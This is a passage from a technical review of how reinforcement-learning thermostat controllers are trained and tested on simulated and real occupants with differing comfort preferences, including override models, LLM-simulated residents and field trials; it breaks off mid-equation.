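The saving in high-demand periods averaged 17% once people could object, and assuming they were content overstated it by 5 percentage points, or nearly a third. The effect of overrides varied widely between houses, changing electricity use in those periods by less than 1% in one and by as much as 34% in another. One household used about 2% more than it would have on the fixed schedule.

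The ten households made 692 overrides in three months, between 29 and 106 each. About a fifth came during the high-demand periods, which made up 4% of the time, so an override was roughly six times as likely in those hours as in others. During training, the controllers learned to cause fewer and smaller overrides, even though the reward didn't penalize overrides directly.

The name "Tolerant" is a little misleading, because the five Tolerant households made 444 of the overrides and the five Average households made 248. The houses differed too, so this doesn't prove that the people caused the difference, but a designer shouldn't assume that someone who likes a cool room is also slow to complain.

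The simulated occupants are fairly crude. Everyone of the same type follows the same rule, so two Average households differ only by chance and by their house. The rule depends only on temperature and time of day, which leaves out the bedtime routines and noisy video calls that Pathak and colleagues found behind many real adjustments. The fixed four-hour limit can also cause odd behaviour. In one house the room fell below 16 °C, and the occupant raised the setting several times, up to 22 °C. The room took about five hours to reach that temperature, and by then the setting had dropped back to just under 20 °C, so the reward penalized the controller for overheating.

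### Four thermal traits

Thermostat records reveal little about how much one person's feelings vary from day to day. To study this, Gauthier, Bourikas and colleagues repeatedly surveyed 258 people in eight office buildings in six countries over 8 to 21 months in *The colours of comfort*. They grouped people by the average and spread of each person's thermal sensation votes, on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot).

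| Trait | Share of people | Average vote | Standard deviation of a person's votes | Neutral temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold, variable | 8% | −1.07 | 1.12 | 24.9 °C |
| Neutral, steady | 32% | −0.03 | 0.70 | 23.9 °C |
| Neutral, variable | 25% | 0.06 | 1.28 | 23.3 °C |
| Slightly warm, steady | 34% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 22.2 °C |

The neutral temperature for a trait is the one at which people with that trait feel neither warm nor cold on average. It is higher for people who often feel cold.

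The most useful finding for a designer is the difference between the two neutral groups. The variable group's votes changed about twice as much with each degree, so the same drift in room temperature bothers its members more. The two groups' average votes are almost the same, so a simulation that varied only the average vote would merge them into one type covering more than half the population.

The neutral temperatures are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 56 people's votes had a statistically significant relationship with temperature, perhaps because the temperature varied little in many of the offices. The 33 participants in India used a different sensation scale, so the traits describe the other 225, 105 of whom worked in one building in Seoul.

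Votes also don't show when someone would adjust the thermostat. A designer could give each simulated person one of the four traits and one of the override rules from Quebec, but would have to guess which traits go with which rules. Even so, a handful of types would improve on common practice. Ihianle and colleagues point out that reinforcement-learning controllers still tend to rely on comfort models of a whole population.

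### Random thermostat changes

Two people who are equally uncomfortable may not both act, and the same person may act on one day and not on the next. Designers can reproduce this variation in EnergyPlus by connecting it to a second program that simulates the occupant. At each step, the second program reads the room conditions, calculates the probability that the occupant will override the thermostat, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below that probability, the program changes the thermostat setting, and EnergyPlus uses the new setting to calculate the next temperatures.

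Korkusuz's complaint formula can produce many kinds of people for such a program. It has separate tolerances for heat, c₁, and for cold, c₂. When the two slopes are both 1, complaints are rarest at a PMV of

x = (c₁ − c₂) / 2

With both tolerances, c₁ and c₂, set to 2, the simulated person's ideal PMV is 0. Setting c₁ to 2.5 and c₂ to 1.5 moves the ideal to +0.5, which represents somebody who likes to feel slightly warm. The tolerances still add up to 4, so this person complains just as often at their ideal as before. The designer can change k, the general readiness to complain, without affecting the preference. Combining each of a few ideals with each of a few values of k gives a population that varies in both preference and readiness to complain.

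Every probability belongs to a particular length of step. If someone has a 12% chance of acting in an hour, the matching chance in a quarter of an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.12)^(1/4) ≈ 3.1%

If a designer used the 12% unchanged in a simulation with 15-minute steps, the simulated person would act almost four times as often as intended.

Each random draw is independent of the last, so these simulated people are as likely to try again after the controller has undone ten of their changes as they were on the first day. One remedy is to reduce k by, say, 10% each time the controller reverses a change. After seven reversals, the person complains less than half as often for the same discomfort. The designer can then test whether a reward based on overrides counts giving up as contentment.

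### Language models as occupants

A designer can have a language model play an occupant by describing the occupant's personality, family and opinion about the heating. Rende, Yilmaz and Ulusoy (2025), in *Negotiating Comfort*, simulated 116 residents of a building with 34 households and one central heating system. They used a small model, Mistral 7B, with winter weather from Ankara.

Each prompt gave a resident's age, traits such as "selfless" or "easily-angered", and preferred temperature range. Every day, each resident suggested a temperature, and the program averaged the suggestions within each family. A representative of each family then saw what friends in other households wanted and cast a vote. The average of those votes set the temperature for the whole building.

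The building stayed at 21 or 22 °C whether the residents had all positive traits, all negative traits or a mixture. The happiness scores the model generated, on a scale of 1 to 100, averaged 91.0 with positive traits, 89.3 with the mixture and 86.0 with negative traits. In the mixed building, assertive residents were about 3 points happier than others and selfless ones nearly 3 points less happy. Residents who preferred temperatures above 27 °C were about 14 points less happy, after the researchers adjusted for the temperatures residents had asked for.

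The steady temperature is weak evidence that the residents found a sensible compromise, because an average of many votes varies much less than the individual votes. If independent votes had a standard deviation of 3 °C, the average of 34 votes would have a standard deviation of 3/√34, or about 0.5 °C. The prompts also shaped the results. They specified that residents are happier when the building's temperature is closer to their preference, so the unhappiness of people who like hot rooms largely follows from the instructions. The prompts included a table of temperature ranges, because without it the model sometimes produced impossible settings such as 1 or 100 degrees.

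Simulating occupants with language models is also slow. Simulating 30 days took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, so a year would take nearly a week. A controller that needs many simulated years of practice would have to train on simpler simulated occupants and face the language-model ones only in a final test.

In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used newer models to test a home assistant that controls thermostats, fans and blinds. The assistant was a language model, not a reinforcement-learning controller. They started with 50 invented Californians and made four versions of each. Two versions put comfort first, and two wanted the air conditioning to run for less time. Within each pair, one volunteered its preferences and the other gave them only when asked. Everything else about the person stayed the same, which is hard to arrange with real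 people.

In one task, the user's arrival time changed while the assistant was preparing the home. In the other, the bedroom became harder to keep cool. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the assistant met comfort-first users' preferences.

| Model playing the users | Preparing the home | Keeping the bedroom comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 37.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
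| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0 | 72.0 |

All three models showed the same gap, so it probably isn't specific to one of them. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because each kind of user had a different test, and limiting running time may be harder than keeping a room comfortable. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a reason to test the assistant with people who care about running time, not as a measurement of real satisfaction.

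Their other experiments suggest caution about individual simulated people. In a study of prices for inspection services, two models played the same customers. With both models, distrust of the person doing the work was the main obstacle for more than 90% of customers, but the two models chose the same price for the same customer only 27% of the time. In a health survey, all 212 simulated patients whose answers could be scored were classed as not taking their medicine as directed. Real patients would surely have varied more. A language model may therefore get a broad pattern right but make the simulated Ana and Ben too similar, or give them preferences that depend on which model is used.

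Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a review of 66 studies. They write that simulated occupants of this kind still depend on "uncalibrated assumptions" about how well generated language reflects people's real thermal preferences. They were discussing two other studies, but the objection applies equally to the Ankara residents and the Californians, because neither group of researchers compared its simulated people with real people's thermal votes or thermostat changes. Neubauer and colleagues add that what people say they would accept doesn't reliably predict what they do. A language model trained on what people write could easily have the same problem.

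In principle, a designer could calibrate the model by describing to it the people and conditions in a database of real comfort votes, asking it how each person would vote, and comparing its answers with the real votes. Until somebody does this for the model in question, a rule fitted to thermostat records is a safer basis for training a controller, even though its simulated occupants give less detailed feedback.

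### Checking a simulated population

Spread is the easiest property to check and also easy to get wrong, because differences between people can look like one person's changes from day to day. In the survey by Gauthier and colleagues, all the votes together had a standard deviation of about 1 step, and one person's votes had an average standard deviation of 0.85. Squaring gives variances, which add up:

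1² − 0.85² ≈ 0.28

Lasting differences between people therefore account for only about 28% of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 0.5 steps. With the rough conversion of 3 °C per step that Awalgaonkar and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 1.6 °C instead of 3 °C. If everyone accepts temperatures within 1 °C of their ideal, a single temperature would suit about 47% of people, compared with 26% for a standard deviation of 3 °C. The estimate is crude because room temperatures and clothing also varied during the survey, but it suggests that a designer who treats all the variation in votes as permanent differences will exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

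The designer also has to check which traits occur together. If half of all households like a warm home and half struggle with the bill, a program that draws these traits independently will give both to 25% of simulated households. If the true figure is 40%, the simulation is missing more than a third of the households that a heavy weight on energy would hurt most. Zhu and colleagues exclude impossible combinations, such as someone who lives alone in a household of several people, but this doesn't make the remaining combinations as common as they are in real life.

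Traits are correlated in real people. Of the people in the "slightly cold" group whose sex Gauthier and colleagues knew, 19 were women and one was a man. In the "slightly warm" group, 26 were women and 44 were men. The exact strength of the link is uncertain because the "slightly cold" group had only one man, but a designer who assigned simulated people to these groups without regard to sex would lose the link.

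A random sample of simulated people can leave out rare types by chance. If a type makes up a share p of the population, the probability that a sample of n people contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. For the 8% of people who often feel cold, a ten-house simulation with one person per house would miss them 43% of the time. A sample needs 36 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, or 299 people if the type makes up 1% of the population.

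Designers can include more of the rare type and correct the average afterwards. Suppose the cold group makes up 25% of a simulated population instead of 8%, and its members average 3 degree-hours of discomfort a day while everyone else averages 1. The unweighted average is 1.5, but weighting each group by its true share gives 0.08 × 3 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.16. The designer should also report the cold group's average of 3, since the corrected average barely reflects it.

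Finally, the simulated people should behave like the recorded ones in ways that the designer didn't build in. If the designer used the records to set how temperature affects overrides, they can check whether the simulation also matches the records on the number of overrides per day, the time of day and how long people wait. Kaspar and colleagues judged the fit of their override curves by whether the coefficients were statistically significant, which shows that temperature is related to overrides but not that the simulated households make the right number of them.

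The simulated households made an override in about 3% of hours, while overrides made up less than 1% of the Quebec records. These figures may not conflict, because the records are five-minute readings, twelve to an hour. Overrides per household per day would be a better measure, and the simulated households averaged about 0.8.

Agreement with past records is also limited evidence, because people made the recorded changes under their own heating schedules. Kaspar and colleagues' curves for turning the heating up are based on indoor temperatures from 14.5 to 23.5 °C. If a new controller lets a room go outside that range, the override rule's predictions are extrapolations.

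## Testing one reward on different people

A designer can simulate people with different preferences, give each of them the same controller, and see who ends up better off. Suman and colleagues did this in 2021 with their smart home controller, which loses one point whenever the occupant changes the temperature or humidity. Few later experiments have tested as directly whether one reward suits different people.

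### One home and four occupants

The occupant in this experiment is also a learning program. It picks one of three activities (rest, leisure or a workout), then decides at each step whether to continue or leave. It also learns to set the temperature and humidity. Its reward consists of a gain for continuing an activity, a penalty for leaving one and a loss for thermal discomfort.

The home's reward is much narrower and doesn't depend on whether the occupant finishes a workout or feels comfortable. Both programs learn, so each adapts to the other.

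Suman and colleagues created four occupants. A is the reference, and B's reward structure is similar to A's. C and D have a different reward structure and a comfort band of a different width. The table shows how many steps each occupant spent adjusting the temperature or humidity and how much reward each collected, without and with the smart home. The last row is a simple average of the four.

| Occupant | Steps adjusting, without | Steps adjusting, with | Occupant's reward, without | Occupant's reward, with |
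|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |
| Average | 20.5 | 20.3 | 257 | 229 |

The home nearly halved the time A spent adjusting and cut B's time by more than a third. It increased C's time by 38% and D's by 18%, and their rewards fell by 25% and 21%, respectively.

The average number of adjusting steps hardly changed, even though the home helped two occupants and harmed two. The average reward fell by 11%, which could be mistaken for moderate harm to everyone, but A and B both gained slightly.

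The number of steps spent adjusting is also a poor measure of how much each occupant lost. D spent only four more steps adjusting, so the home's score would make it look only slightly worse off, but D's own reward fell by 54. Most of that loss probably came from things the home's reward ignores, such as discomfort or abandoned activities.

The rewards of different occupants aren't comparable, because C and D earn theirs under different rules from A. For example, C's reward of 264 without the home doesn't mean that C was happier than A. The useful comparison is between the same occupant's results with and without the home. The experiment provides this comparison for all four occupants, which is a strength.

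### How a small error can change what someone does

With the home running, C kept switching between activities. This happened because an occupant leaves an activity when the Q-value, or estimated return, of leaving is higher than that of continuing. The home affects that comparison through the temperature, because discomfort lowers the Q-value of continuing.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how little it takes. Suppose an activity has five steps left, each worth 1. Leaving costs 2, and another activity would then bring 5. If the discomfort at the current temperature costs d per step, then

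Q(continue) = 5 − 5d

Q(leave) = −2 + 5 = 3

This ignores discounting and the option of changing the temperature. At d = 0.2, continuing is worth 4 and the occupant stays. At d = 0.5, continuing is worth 2.5 and the occupant leaves. If the penalty for leaving were 4 instead of 2, leaving would be worth 1, and the occupant would stay until d passed 0.8. The same slightly wrong temperature can therefore make one occupant leave an activity while another continues.

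Switching activities may not end an occupant's discomfort, because the new activity has a different metabolic rate and so a different comfortable temperature, which the home may also set slightly wrong. If an occupant responds to discomfort by switching activities without touching the controls, the home loses no points, so its reward doesn't discourage the switching.

*How Smart Homes Alter Human Behavior* (2022), which the Indonesian university BINUS reprinted from IEEE Spectrum, reports that the home was generally good at predicting preferences, but when it was slightly off, people spent more time changing the temperature and their activities than they would have without it. François Rivest, one of the researchers, called this "the opposite of the smart home objective".

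### Two occupants at once

Four further experiments put two occupants in the home together. Some pairs behaved normally, while others had the same problems as C had alone, changing activity often and spending more time on the controls. The home's behaviour also became biased towards whichever occupant gave more feedback.

That bias follows from counting changes. Suppose Ana and Ben share a room, and Ana makes one change a day for each degree the room is outside her band of 20 to 22 °C. Ben makes two for each degree outside his band of 24 to 26 °C. Between 22 and 24 °C, the total number of changes per day is

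(T − 22) + 2(24 − T) = 26 − T

The total is 4 at 22 °C, 3 at 23 °C and 2 at 24 °C, so the home settles at 24 °C, where Ben is comfortable and Ana is two degrees too warm. If Ana were the one who made two changes per degree, the home would settle at 22 °C, even if their discomfort were no different.

BINUS reports that some of the simulated pairs also reordered their tasks to spend less time changing the temperature. This may be a sensible arrangement, or it may mean that someone exercises at an inconvenient hour because the room is the right temperature then. The home gets the same credit in both cases, so a test that counts only thermostat changes would miss the difference. Recording when people do things, and for how long, would reveal it.

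### What the experiment doesn't separate

C and D differ from A in both their reward structure and the width of their comfort band, so the results don't show which difference caused the harm. Testing one occupant with A's reward structure and C's comfort band, and another with C's reward structure and A's band, would help separate the two effects. If only the occupant with C's reward structure did badly, the band would not be the main cause.

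C's metabolic rates also run in reverse order, as if resting produced more heat than a workout. A home controller that had learned to cool the room for A's workouts would do the opposite of what C needs. Some of C's loss may come from this reversal, which few real people would show.

The paper's most important ambiguity is whether the home was trained only with A and then tested with the others, or trained afresh with each occupant. A policy trained with A may fail with C simply because C wants something else, even if the reward formula works well for both. But if the home learned from C's own changes and still made C worse off, either the formula is at fault or the two programs adapted badly to each other.

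D's result is weaker evidence than C's because the paper's discussion of D contradicts its table. D's increase of four adjusting steps is also small enough that repeating the training might change it.

No real people took part, and Ali Etemad, another of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that he would like real data to compare with the simulations. The experiment shows that a home using one reward formula can help some simulated occupants and harm others, but not how many real people would be harmed. Suman and colleagues published the study in a journal in August 2022. The same group's earlier paper, *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments* (2021), describes a home designed to recognize its occupant.

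### Training on one person and testing on another

A designer can avoid the confusion about training by putting the results in a table, with a row for each person or group the controller trained on and a column for each person it then served. For Ana and Ben, the entries are degrees outside the comfort band.

| Trained on | Temperature it holds | Ana | Ben | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
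| Ana | 21 °C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ben | 25 °C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both, without knowing who is home | 23 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two zeros come from testing each controller on the person it was trained on. They show that the reward formula and the learning method can work for both Ana and Ben when each has their own controller. The threes come from testing each controller on the other person. A paper that trained and tested a controller only on Ana would report perfect comfort.

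The table also shows how much of a person's discomfort comes from a mismatch and how much from a limit on the equipment. Suppose the heating can't be set above 23 °C, as in the eight-zone home described earlier. A controller trained on Ben would leave him 1 °C outside his band, and one trained on Ana would leave him 3 °C outside. Knowing Ben's preferences better could remove two of those three degrees, but removing the third would require a higher limit on the heating.

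With equal numbers of Anas and Bens, 23 °C has both the lowest mean and the lowest worst case in the table. With three Anas for every Ben, 22 °C has a mean of 0.5 and a worst case of 2, while 23 °C has 1 for both. A researcher who reports only the mean chooses 22 °C for the readers and hides that it is worse for Ben than 23 °C.

The designer should test a reward formula by training a separate controller with each person and comparing the results. If a manufacturer will ship a finished policy to many homes, the designer should test that same policy, unchanged, on each person. Both tests could use Suman and colleagues' four occupants, and running both would show how much of C's loss came from the formula.

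### People the controller has never met

Even a full table for Ana and Ben can make a controller look better than it is, because both took part in training. Suppose a more elaborate controller learns to tell them apart and holds 21 °C for Ana and 25 °C for Ben. It scores zero for both, which is better than holding 23 °C for everyone. Then Carla, who is comfortable from 22 to 24 °C, moves in. If the controller treats every newcomer as either Ana or Ben, the temperature will be 1 °C outside her band either way, whereas the simpler controller would have kept it within her band.

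Carla is a held-out user, someone whose preferences played no part in training. The usual way to test on held-out users is to train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat for each person. Testing the controller on new days from Ana, after training it on her other days, is a much easier test because it has already learned what she likes.

Research on wearable sensors gives a rough idea of how much easier it is to predict comfort for people whose data were used in training. Spanodimitriou, Ejaz and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, reviewed 117 studies, 52 of which built models to predict comfort. Only eight of the 52 tested on people left out of training. Among studies that reported accuracy, the median was 85% for held-out people and 90% when a common way of splitting the data let the same people appear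 in both training and testing. The reviewers think the difference comes mostly from models identifying the person. Each person's heart rate and skin temperature have a characteristic pattern, and a model that has linked this pattern to "usually too warm" can predict the person's next comfort rating without detecting how warm they are now.

The gap of five percentage points is only a rough indication, because it compares six studies with 25 others that used different people, sensors and questions. Spanodimitriou and colleagues consider testing on people whose data trained the model the right test when each user will calibrate the model before relying on it. Such a test doesn't show that the model works for people it has no data on.

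Some information about new users is available on the first day. *Leveraging Personal Data to Enhance Machine Learning for Personalized Comfort Measurement* tested its models on held-out people and found that personal data such as age, sex and body mass index were important inputs when few sensors were available. A designer can run the held-out test with and without this information to see whether it is worth asking for.

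Simulated populations need more care, because a new simulated person may have the same preferences as the people in training. In the Quebec simulation, every Average household followed the same override rule, so a controller trained on four of them and tested on the fifth would face a new house and new random draws, but no new preferences. The designer should hold out a whole type, such as everyone who likes a room above 24 °C, and also test combinations that were missing from training. If the controller keeps learning after it starts serving someone, the test should report that person's discomfort on the first day as well as after several weeks, because a controller that eventually suits Carla may still give her an unpleasant month.

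### Reporting each person's result

With four occupants, a researcher can report every person's result. Ihianle and colleagues did something similar with 14 participants, comparing three reinforcement-learning controllers person by person. They tested the controllers in a simplified environment based on the wearable data, without real heating equipment or a validated model of room temperature. The comparison can therefore show that a controller treats two people differently, but not what temperatures either would experience in a building.

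With hundreds of simulated people, the designer has to summarize the results. A mean, a median and the average for the worst-off tenth would cover most of what matters. The result for the single worst-off person is less useful in a large simulation, because adding people can make it worse but never better.

It also helps to report how many people the controller made worse off than they were without it. In Suman and colleagues' home, it made two of the four people worse off. A buyer might reasonably want to know this number, and calculating it doesn't require comparing one person's reward with another's. The number also needs a threshold for small changes, or B's one-point gain would count as much as A's seven-point gain.

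Results for individual real people are noisier. Kang, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics*, followed 41 people in Massachusetts and Colorado. In the part of the study that asked about satisfaction, 192 of 1,492 votes (13%) were dissatisfied. Suppose everyone's true rate were exactly 13% and a researcher collected 30 votes from each of 20 people. The standard error for one person would be about 6 percentage points, and the highest rate among the 20 would typically be around 25%, so one person would seem twice as dissatisfied as average purely by chance. Before redesigning the reward for that person, the researcher should collect more votes and see whether the difference persists.

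### Measuring something other than the reward

A test can't reveal a fault in the reward formula if the same formula both trains the controller and grades it. In a simulation, the designer can calculate how many degree-hours each person spends outside their own comfort band, whatever the reward contains. Other useful measures are the number of thermostat changes, how many of those the controller reversed, the activities people abandoned, and energy use. The designer should report each measure separately for every person, because combining them brings back the original problem of choosing weights.

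Suman and colleagues used the occupant's own reward as such a measure. It showed the harm to D, whose thermostat changes had increased only slightly. Researchers can't look up a real person's hidden reward, so they have to use votes instead. They should ask for votes at random times, because if people vote only when they choose to, those who complain readily will dominate the results, just as they dominate a reward based on overrides.

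A comfort formula is a weak substitute for votes, even if the controller didn't train on it. Kang and colleagues tested ASHRAE's adaptive model, which relies on outdoor temperatures. Of the 1,300 satisfied votes, 82% came from conditions inside the range that the model expects 80% of people to accept, as did 79% of the 192 dissatisfied votes. Knowing that a room was inside the range therefore barely helped to tell whether the person in it was dissatisfied. The formula still got 75% of all votes right, because most of the votes were satisfied.

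### Trials in real buildings

Few researchers have tested controllers on real people in a way that shows who benefited. Of the 117 wearable-sensor studies that Spanodimitriou and colleagues reviewed, only five controlled a building or a heating device. Three of those adjusted the equipment in response to the sensors, and only one, by Deng and Chen, did so in an occupied building. Their system combined comfort predictions for 24 office workers to choose a shared temperature. It improved satisfaction for the group, though some of the 24 may have been less comfortable than before.

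*Experimental insights on CIRLEM*, by Hosseini, Papadopoulos and colleagues, describes the most extensive recent trial of reinforcement learning, which ran from April 2023 to March 2024 in Grenoble, France. Every 15 minutes, the controller chose new settings for eight rooms: five staff offices, an interns' office, a laboratory and a classroom. Its original reward gave a room a comfort score of 1 inside a standard temperature range and 0.5 outside it. All eight rooms had the same comfort category, so the score did not account for who was in them. Comfort normally had half the weight in the reward, but only 15% when the building was using unusually large amounts of energy.

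Occupants could use a screen in the room to change the settings, but the controller replaced their choice within 15 minutes. Their changes didn't affect the reward, although the controller used the new setting as the starting point for its next decision. Hosseini and colleagues were still developing a reward that would treat these changes as a sign of how satisfied people were.

They measured energy use 18% below what a model of past years predicted, although the controller was working properly only 59% of the time. With a simpler weather adjustment, cooling used 7% less energy than the previous summer, and heating energy barely changed. To assess comfort, they calculated monthly dissatisfaction in each of the five staff offices, and it mostly followed the same pattern as before the trial. In an office with one regular user, this is close to a result for one person. But the formula is based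 on ASHRAE's adaptive model, so it would give Ana and Ben identical scores in identical rooms.

The occupants also answered surveys, up to twice a week or whenever they felt uncomfortable. Hosseini and colleagues combined the answers from all the rooms by month and compared them with the formula's results. The two followed similar patterns, which supports using the formula to track a whole floor over a year but doesn't show that it was right about any one occupant.

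The trial also shows why independent votes are worth collecting. Partway through, the researchers replaced the comfort score with the formula's likelihood of dissatisfaction, which is about 4% at the ideal temperature and 15% three degrees away. As printed, the new reward adds this likelihood instead of subtracting it, so more dissatisfaction would raise the reward. The error is presumably only in the paper. If the program had the same error, the reward would have been high while the offices became less comfortable, and only the survey or the temperature records would have revealed the problem.

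Trials in homes have collected even less. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) ran a reinforcement-learning controller in a house for 30 days and estimated an energy saving of 21%, with an uncertainty range from 3% to 38%. Occupants could fill in a form whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times. One complaint came on the second day, when the indoor temperature dropped, and the controller then gave comfort a higher priority. The other evidence of comfort was an average PPD based on assumed clothing and activity.

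*Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) used a similar form in a test of predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building instead of learning from rewards. The form received one response, which reported mild dissatisfaction. Average PPD was 7.2% with the new controller and 8.5% without it. The researchers called the PPD results encouraging but not definitive. As with overrides, a low number of complaints doesn't prove that everybody was comfortable.

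A study can collect plenty of feedback from a larger group and still leave individuals out of its results. In *Occupant-Feedback-Integrated Model Predictive Control for Air Conditioning*, Sreenivasan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested another predictive controller in an 850-square-metre space in a Singapore commercial building. People scanned a code with their phones and voted "too cold", "OK" or "too hot". Every 18 minutes, the program counted the votes in each of 11 zones. If at least 20% of the estimated occupants had voted and a clear majority was uncomfortable, it moved the target PMV by 0.2, keeping it between −0.5 and +0.5.

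Sreenivasan and colleagues report that the controller responded appropriately to feedback in 82.4% of cases, meaning that the temperature moved in the requested direction. If seven people in a zone vote "too hot" and three vote "too cold", the appropriate response under the voting rule is to cool the zone, even though this makes the other three colder. They also found that the average target stayed close to a PMV of 0, which they take as support for PMV. However, the target could never move more than half a step from 0, and requests for warmer and cooler rooms partly cancel out in an average. If Ana and Ben voted in opposite directions every day, the average would be the same as for two people who were content.

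*Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* reports estimated PMV and thermal votes separately for each of its four participants, who sat in different parts of a laboratory room in January 2025. In two of the four test scenarios, two participants had the same assigned activity and clothing but sat in different positions. Comparing their results helps to separate the effect of position from that of activity. Each scenario lasted 40 minutes per control point, which is long enough to see whether the room becomes comfortable but not whether people get used to the controller, work against it or give up.

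An older trial followed people for longer, but with lighting instead of heating. The University of Texas' *lightlearn published in building environment* describes a reinforcement-learning controller that ran for eight weeks in five offices and learned each occupant's behaviour. Lighting is an easier case than heating because a lamp responds immediately. People can tell at once whether they like the new setting, and the controller can link their reaction to what it just did. A heating controller may have to wait half an hour for the room to change.

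The methods that Kang and colleagues used in their 20 homes would suit a heating trial that reports comfort for each person. They sent short surveys at random times when people were at home and awake. They also asked people to change the thermostat through a phone app, which recorded who had made each change. That phase of the study tested no new controller. A trial could test one by switching between two controllers every week or two, so that each person experienced both in similar weather.

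To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one person's dissatisfaction from 13% to 26%, at the usual 5% significance level, such a trial would need about 140 votes from that person under each controller. At three votes a day, that takes about seven weeks per controller. Kang and colleagues collected fewer than 40 satisfaction votes per person, on average, in six months. Researchers can reduce the number of votes needed by asking how dissatisfied people are instead of only whether they are, or by looking for larger effects. They cannot reduce it by pooling everyone's votes, because that would remove the differences they are trying to measure.

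The same study suggests that differences between people at home may be small. In the six homes where both people had answered at least 30 surveys, a person's mean comfortable temperature was on average 0.6 °C from the group's mean, and two people in the same household differed by 0.4 °C. These figures probably understate how much preferences differ, because the researchers averaged the temperatures at which people reported being comfortable, and people can report comfort only at temperatures they experience. If Ana and Ben lived together at 23 °C and each was satisfied some of the time, their averages would both be close to 23 °C, even if Ana would rather have 21 °C and Ben 25 °C. To discover those preferences, a person or a controller would have to try those temperatures.

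## Adapting the reward to each person

A controller that tries different temperatures still needs a way to use people's reactions to improve control for each of them. The method differs with what the controller has to learn. If Ana and Ben take turns using a room, it may only have to identify which of them is there. In other homes, it has to estimate how much comfort someone would give up to save energy, what temperature they like, or how they feel at the moment.

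### Recognizing who is home

The simplest way to find out who is home is to ask, for example with a button on the thermostat. The home in *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments* instead infers the occupant's identity from the temperature and humidity they settle on. It is given the current activity. Each episode covers three activities, with the same person home alone throughout.

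For each known occupant, the home stores a Q-table and a profile. The profile holds a mean and a standard deviation for temperature and for humidity during each activity, 12 numbers in all. The home estimates them from readings taken while the occupant leaves the controls alone.

Bayes' rule determines how far each new reading T should shift the home's belief about who is there:

P(Ana | T) = P(T | Ana) P(Ana) / [P(T | Ana) P(Ana) + P(T | Ben) P(Ben)]

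Suppose the stored means are 21 °C for Ana and 25 °C for Ben, both with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the home has no idea which of them has arrived. A reading of 22 °C is one degree from Ana's mean and three from Ben's. With bell-shaped distributions, the reading is more likely under Ana's profile by a factor of

exp[(3² − 1²) / (2 × 1.5²)] ≈ 5.9

The probability that Ana is home rises from 0.5 to 5.9 / 6.9, or about 0.86. The next update starts from this value, and a second reading of 22 °C raises it to about 0.97.

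To choose an action, the home averages the Q-tables, weighting each by the probability b(i) that person i is there:

Q(s, a) = Σ b(i) × Q_i(s, a)

If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, the best temperature is the average of the two ideals, weighted by the probability that each person is home. That is 23 °C before any reading, 21.6 °C after the first and 21.1 °C after the second, so the temperature moves toward one person's ideal only as the evidence for that person grows. But this average doesn't account for the value of learning who is home, so the controller will never try a temperature just because Ana and Ben would react to it differently.

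At the end of the episode, the home compares the occupant's temperatures and humidities with every stored profile. If the closest profile differs by more than a set threshold, the home creates a new profile with an empty Q-table. Otherwise, it replaces the values in the closest profile with the average of the old and new ones.

The researchers tested the home with two to five simulated occupants. They compared its method for identifying occupants with two neural networks that learn from sequences of readings and actions: an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, and a transformer, which processes the whole sequence each time. The table shows how often each method identified the occupant correctly.

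| Occupants | Profiles with Bayes' rule | LSTM | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 88% | 91% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 70% | 76% | 25% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% | 69% | 20% |

The transformer's small lead with three and five occupants may not be real. The paper also lists accuracy for each occupant, and the profile method's figures average 93% with three occupants and 69% with five, at least as high as the transformer's accuracy. The profile method is also much smaller, with about 10,000 parameters for five occupants compared with the transformer's 194,000 or so.

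These occupants were hard to tell apart because their metabolic rates for the same activity differed by at most 0.15, which moves the ideal temperature by roughly a degree. Ana and Ben differ by four degrees, so they should be easier to distinguish, although real people are less regular than simulated ones. Knowing the activity also helped, since identifying people took longer when the researchers kept one set of numbers for the whole episode instead of one for each activity.

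A home that recognized its occupants raised their average reward only slightly. With two occupants, the average rose from 284 without the home to 291 with it. With five, it rose from 283 to 286, a gain smaller than the reported variation of about 4 points. Suman and colleagues didn't test a home with a single Q-table for everybody, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from telling people apart.

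In a real home, the method could also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose the controller mistakes Ben for Ana and holds the room at 21 °C, and Ben puts on a jumper instead of changing the thermostat. Each reading of 21 °C then raises the estimated probability that Ana is there, even though the controller produced that temperature. The formula also treats each reading as new evidence, although readings a few minutes apart are nearly identical. A designer could limit both problems by updating the estimate only when someone changes a setting.

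### Changing the trade-off without retraining

Even if the controller's inputs show that Ana is home, they may not show how she weighs comfort against energy this month. A weight-conditioned policy takes these weights as an input, so she can change them without retraining the controller.

Such a program estimates a separate return for each objective and combines them only when it has to act. Suppose that heating now leads to a total discomfort of 1 and an energy use of 4, while waiting leads to a discomfort of 5 and an energy use of 1. With a weight of ω on energy,

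Q(heat) = −(1 − ω) × 1 − ω × 4 = −1 − 3ω

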